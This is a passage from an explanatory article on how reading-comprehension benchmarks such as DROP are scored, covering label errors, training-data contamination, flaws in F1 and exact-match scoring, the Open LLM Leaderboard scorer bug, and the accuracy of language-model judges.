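| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.2 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 91.6 | 3 |
| OpenAI o1 | 90.2 | 0 or 2, depending on reasoning effort |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.3 | 6 |
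| OpenAI o1-mini | 83.9 | 3 |
| GPT-4o (later versions for the errors) | 83.7 | 3 or 4 |

The two columns are almost unrelated. R1 is more than eight points ahead of o1-mini in F1, yet it made six errors on the checked questions and o1-mini made three. Those counts are too close to show which model reads better, but they are enough to show that R1's lead in F1 does not reflect an equally large lead in reading. Much of the F1 lead probably comes from how each model words its answers and from faults in DROP's scoring. For the same reason, the 4.2-point gap between R1 and the human score is not good evidence that people read DROP passages better.

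Scores on the checked questions may be slightly too high, because the researchers decided what was ambiguous after seeing the models' answers and added any acceptable answer a model had given to the list of correct ones. But they never looked at questions on which every model agreed with the reference answer, so some faults must remain.

The people who scored 96.4 on DROP were its own researchers, who knew what kind of answer the dataset expected. This helps explain how they scored so high when almost a fifth of the questions have something wrong with them. Many of the 41 discarded questions had several acceptable answers, and someone who knows the conventions will often pick the recorded one.

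### Asking what happened second

A low average error rate can hide a question that several models get wrong. In the study by Vendrow and colleagues, the median model missed under 3% of the checked DROP questions, but nine models missed the same one. It asks whether the Russian blockade of Azov or the Treaty of Constantinople "happened second", and the correct answer is the treaty. R1 reasoned that "the blocking of Azov happened first, then the Treaty later", but answered with the blockade.

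To test a pattern they suspected, the researchers had GPT-4o write 50 new historical passages, each with two clearly ordered events. They asked which event happened second, once with the events in each order, which made 100 questions. Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Small got more than 85% of them wrong, compared with 50% for guessing. Many of the other models got at least a quarter wrong.

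This has the same form as a contrast set, since changing "first" to "second" reverses the answer, but these models fail for a different reason than MTMSN. They often worked out the order of events correctly and said so, then answered as if asked which came first. A likely reason is that questions about the order of two events mostly ask that. All of the models date from January 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well not make this error. Either way, the error would not have shown up in their DROP scores.

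### Test questions in the training data

A language model may also have been trained on the test. DROP's development questions and answers have been public since 2019, and its passages come from Wikipedia. DeepSeek removed training text that shared any run of ten words or word pieces with a test question or its solution. It acknowledges in its report that this filter can't catch paraphrases and that benchmarks released before 2024 may be affected.

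Training on the test would raise a model's score, while faulty reference answers lower it, so the two problems partly cancel out by an unknown amount. A model that had memorized DROP's answers would also repeat the wrong ones, such as the 12 days between the battle and the executions. Vendrow and colleagues found their six mislabelled questions because at least one model gave a different answer from the recorded one, which is weak evidence that models do more than repeat memorized answers. Other models may have given the recorded answer, and a model can memorize some answers and not others.

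Altered questions are a better check for memorization, because a memorized answer will be wrong once an edit has changed the correct answer. This works only if the model hasn't already seen the edited questions. Gardner and colleagues published theirs in 2020, so a model could by now have trained on them too.

Destructive tests have the same use. When Majmudar and Filatova tested models on damaged linguistics puzzles, the more recent ones rarely abstained and often still gave the correct translation. As with NeRd and the shuffled questions, a correct answer to a damaged puzzle doesn't show whether the model remembered the answer or worked it out from what was left.

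Other researchers have tried to rule out memorization from the start. Majmudar and Filatova describe *TreeCut*, which uses a program to generate new arithmetic problems and then removes a step needed for the solution, guaranteeing that the problem has no answer. They also mention *LingOly-TOO*, which changes the written form of linguistics puzzles so that remembering the originals helps less. Researchers could alter DROP similarly by changing the names, dates and scores in a football report and recalculating the answers.

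## Errors in automatic scoring

Wording and faulty scoring probably explain much of DeepSeek-R1's lead over o1-mini on DROP. String matching worked better for span models, which copy their answers from the passage. Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, had people judge the answers of three span models on SQuAD 1.1:

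| | EM | F1 | Judged by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 71.6 | 80.8 | 83.3 |
| XLNet | 88.6 | 94.2 | 96.7 |
| LUKE | 89.8 | 95.0 | 96.8 |

F1 scored each model roughly two points too low but ranked the models correctly. It is much less reliable when a language model answers in a full sentence or adds an explanation.

### Equivalent answers

Some mismatches occur even between spans of the same passage. These are among the examples that Bulian and colleagues give:

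| Question | Reference | Answer | F1 | Is it right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose army liberated Warsaw in 1806? | Napoleon's | Napoleon | 0 | Yes |
| How far will sea levels rise by 2100? | 50–140 cm | 0.5–1.4 m | 0 | Yes |
| Besides sunny days, what is typical of Southern California's weather? | infrequent rain | rain | 0.7 | No |
| How are NP and co-NP believed to be related? | NP is not equal to co-NP | P is not equal to NP | 0.8 | No |

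"Tomayto, Tomahto" (Bulian et al., 2022) defines an answer as equivalent to the reference answer if it keeps all the important information and adds nothing misleading or excessive. Under this definition, "infrequent rain" could replace "rain" as an answer, but not the reverse, whereas F1 gives the same score whichever of the two is the reference.

The researchers collected over 23,000 judgements of answers that did not exactly match a reference, and 55% of these judgements were "equivalent". The share was 70% on SQuAD's training questions, which have one reference each. It was about 45% on the development questions, probably because these have several references and many answers with harmless differences matched one of them.

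BEM, a BERT model trained to judge, given the question, whether two answers are equivalent, matched human judgements on 90% of the test pairs. Treating answers as equivalent when F1 was at least 0.5 matched them on only 76%, but a better cutoff raised that to 83%, so about half of BEM's advantage came from the poorly chosen F1 cutoff.

### DROP's number rule

Ordinary F1 gives partial credit for shared words, so on DROP it would score "13 yards" at 0.5 against a reference answer of "12 yards", even though the calculation is wrong. Dua and colleagues therefore set F1 to 0 when the numbers in the answer and the reference do not match, however many other words they share.

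The code is more lenient than this description. The file *tatqa_metric.py* on GitHub, adapted from DROP's scorer, still contains the function for the check, although it leaves the check switched off for its own dataset. An answer passes if it has at least one number in common with the reference, or if the reference has no numbers. Ordinary F1 then applies:

| Reference | Answer | Ordinary F1 | F1 with the number rule |
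|---|---|---|---|
| 12 yards | 13 yards | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3 March 1992 | 2 March 1992 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 12 | 12 or 13 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

BiDAF answered one DROP question about a date in 1992 with the wrong day. That answer gets two thirds of the credit because the month and year match, while a numerical answer that is off by one yard gets none. A system can also get half the credit by giving two numbers when only one is correct.

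### DROP on the Open LLM Leaderboard

The number rule works only if the scoring program recognizes the numbers. In late 2023, Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard*, a public ranking of openly available models, added DROP, scored with evaluation software from the research group EleutherAI. Most models scored below 10 F1, including some that did well on the leaderboard's other tests.

Part of the cause was the way DROP's scorer cleans up text. SQuAD's clean-up, as Naver's *Official evaluation script for v1.1 of the SQuAD dataset* shows, deletes every punctuation mark, so 1.5 and 15 become the same string. DROP's scorer treats numbers separately:

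1. It splits the answer into pieces at spaces and hyphens.
2. It removes punctuation from any piece that is not already a number.
3. It converts each number to a standard form, so "10" becomes "10.0" and "1,001,360" becomes "1001360.0".
4. It removes articles and extra white space.

Suppose the reference is "10" and the model writes "10", two line breaks, and then "Passage: The 2011 census recorded a population of 1,001,360". The program does not split at line breaks, so the first piece contains "10", the line breaks and "Passage:". Step 3 leaves this piece unchanged because it is not a number. Step 4 separates the "10", but by then the reference has become "10.0". The strings differ, so the correct answer gets zero.

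A percentage sign can also prevent a match. Ho and colleagues mention the answer "93.5%", which fails to match the reference "93.5". Because the sign keeps "93.5%" from being read as a number, step 2 removes both the sign and the decimal point, leaving 935.

The leaderboard's models also stopped generating text at the first full stop, including a decimal point, so an answer of 12.25 was cut off at 12. Hugging Face examined five models in detail with a team called Zeno, and none of them got any decimal answers right.

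The same setting lowered the scores of good models because they imitated the prompt. The prompt contained worked examples, so after answering, these models began writing a plausible next passage and continued to its first full stop. In the census example, eight words remain after cleaning, and only one is the answer. Even if the program had recognized the 10, precision would have been 1/8 and F1 0.22.

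Hugging Face cut each stored answer at its first line break and scored it again. The new DROP scores agreed well with the models' results on other tests, but this method could not restore the missing digits of decimals. In 10% of cases, the reference was a decimal and the model's answer began correctly before being cut off. Many other answers ended in a number that might also have been incomplete. Hugging Face estimated that it would have to rerun more than half of the examples. The original update, which included two other new benchmarks, had taken eight years of GPU time.

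New runs would also have needed a new scorer, because EleutherAI's closely followed the official DROP code. Hugging Face removed DROP from its leaderboard "until a new version arises", and the leaderboard's second edition, in June 2024, used six other benchmarks. The evaluation toolkit EvalScope still scores DROP by EM and F1.

### Rankings when people judge the answers

A scoring method that took ten points from every system would still rank them correctly. Kamalloo and colleagues tested whether exact match (EM) and F1 rank systems correctly, using human judgements of 12 systems' answers to questions from Natural Questions. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of systems in the same order, −1 if they put every pair in opposite orders, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Agreement with the human ranking was 0.23 for EM and 0.37 for F1.

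Two of the 12 systems were versions of InstructGPT, which often answered in sentences. Without them, τ for exact match, calculated from the published scores, rises to about 0.66. So exact match ranked the ten older systems reasonably well and failed mainly when comparing them with InstructGPT.

Language models also differ greatly from one another in how they word answers. Ho and colleagues scored eight models on about 1,000 DROP questions, then had a language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, decide whether the answers that failed exact match were correct. Four of the models show how much the order can change:

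| | EM | F1 | Correct according to Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 45.6 | 56.0 | 75.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 34.2 | 50.8 | 83.3 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 13.9 | 25.6 | 78.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.1 | 8.8 | 60.6 |

Mixtral's exact match score of 0.1 is almost useless as a measure of its reading comprehension. Gemma scores almost 32 points higher than Qwen 2 on exact match but three points lower when the judge scores the answers.

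Scoring errors do not always change how systems rank. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) compared string matching with human judgement for five systems. Every system's rank differed between the two methods on Natural Questions, but the order was the same on TriviaQA.

### Language models as judges

An evaluator can use a language model as a judge by giving it the question, the reference answer and the answer to be scored, and asking whether that answer is correct. In the study by Ho and colleagues, Qwen 2.5's decisions on 1,288 answers correlated at 0.85 with human judgements, compared with 0.40 for F1 and 0.22 for exact match. The exact-match correlation is probably too low for an ordinary test, because the sample must have contained unusually few exact matches. None of Llama 3.1 70B's answers in the sample matched exactly, although its exact-match score was 34 on DROP and 61 on Quoref.

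Qwen 2.5's scores correlated with human judgments at 0.90 for numbers but only 0.35 for occupations, based on 72 answers. For a question about which profession two men shared, the reference answer was "actor", but the judge accepted a list that also included screenwriter, director, producer and singer. The human annotator rejected that list.

More recent studies usually report how often a judge and a person agree, but a judge with a high agreement rate can still have a large bias. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), a test of little-known facts, GPT-5.6-Sol as the judge agreed with human annotators on 90% to 93% of answers from four models. Its errors mostly cancelled out, so it overstated the share of complete answers by only 1.4 points on average and ranked the models correctly. The largest overstatement, 2.0 points, was for its own answers.

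*Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports a similar agreement rate, 88.3%, for a judge of answers to legal questions. But the judge wrongly rejected 10.8% of all answers and wrongly accepted only 0.9%. It therefore gave the tested model a score of 62.1%, while people gave it 72.0%.

A second judge may not catch the first judge's errors. The two judges in *CulturalRiddles* (2026) shared about two thirds of their mistakes. Each rejected 25% to 29% of valid answers that differed from the reference, compared with about 5% of answers that annotators had simply marked correct.

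The likely reason is that a judge relies on the reference even when it is incomplete or out of date. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, compared several scorers with human fact-checks of 384 answers to questions from Natural Questions and TriviaQA. Most of the answers came from language models:

| Scorer | Average credit given to wrong answers | Average credit withheld from right answers |
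|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1% | 82% |
| F1 | 7% | 67% |
| BEM | 40% | 15% |
| Language model, yes or no | 3% | 20% |
| FactForm | 7% | 8% |

BEM, which was trained on short spans, scored wrong answers far too high here. Kamalloo and colleagues had already found a milder form of this problem in 2023. BEM accepted 18 of the 47 InstructGPT answers that contained claims the annotators could not support. InstructGPT itself accepted 30 when used as the judge, and GPT-4 accepted nine.

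Feng and colleagues' FactForm accepts answers that match a reference and checks the others against facts from Wikipedia. It retrieves these facts using only the question, so a wrong answer cannot influence the search. Most of its gain over the plain judge comes from accepting correct answers that were missing from the references.

### Recognizing an abstention

A span model abstains by returning an empty answer, which a program can easily detect. A language model might write "unanswerable", ask for clarification or explain what the passage leaves out, so a program that searches for fixed phrases can miss some abstentions. It can also mistake an answer for an abstention. A search for "not provided" would do so in an example from Ho and colleagues, where a model says that the exact date when a town's occupation ended "is not provided in the context", then works out the correct date from the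 day of the week.

Xie and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to identify abstentions in their study of models that can search. A response could give partial information and still count as an abstention if it did not commit to an answer. The judge's labels matched a person's 84% of the time. In 10 of the 16 disagreements, only the judge labeled the response an abstention, so the reported abstention rates may be slightly too high. A constant bias would cancel out when comparing the same model with and without search. But most of the models lost only a few points when they could search, and the judge makes too many errors to measure such small changes reliably.

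Scoring errors can also lead a system to abstain too often. In a pilot study, Feng and colleagues had two models answer questions and state their confidence, then used exact match to choose rules for adjusting that confidence. Exact match marked 42% of the correct answers in the test as wrong, so the chosen rules tended to lower the models' confidence in correct answers. A system that gave only answers with an adjusted confidence of at least 0.8 would withhold 57 more correct answers per 100 than it would using the original confidence, and only 8 more wrong ones. The effect was much smaller on a new set of questions, where it could have been due to chance.

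### Reasons to keep string matching

String matching saves little money when testing a single model. Feng and colleagues report a cost of $0.0008 per answer for a plain judge, so scoring all 9,536 DROP development questions would cost about $8. The saving matters more in reinforcement learning, where a model may produce millions of answers.

A stronger argument is that the same program always gives the same answers the same score. When Feng and colleagues ran their plain judges twice, the scores for an answer changed by 0.016 to 0.021 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Switching to a different judge can change scores more. The three judges in the study by Ho and colleagues gave Mixtral DROP scores of 60.6, 69.2 and 72.4, so results from papers that use different judges are hard to compare. A company can also change a hosted model without notice.

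Errors in string matching can also be traced to a line of code and corrected, unlike those of a language model judge. Hugging Face could follow a correct "10" through each step of the scorer and find where it went wrong. Reproducibility alone would not have exposed the bug, because it produced the same wrong scores every time.

Evaluators can make string matching less strict by writing reference answers as patterns that allow several wordings. Kamalloo and colleagues tested this on CuratedTREC, an older question set that uses such patterns. The scores were still 9.9 points too low on average, but the ranking of seven systems matched the human ranking, except for the order of the two InstructGPT versions.

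Another option is to accept exact matches automatically and send only the remaining answers to a judge. Ho and colleagues found that this gave nearly the same scores as judging every answer. FactForm's extra fact-checking costs about four times as much as a plain judge and does not always help. On answers that the original reference-based labels marked correct, FactForm's average error was 0.24, compared with 0.19 for the plain judge.
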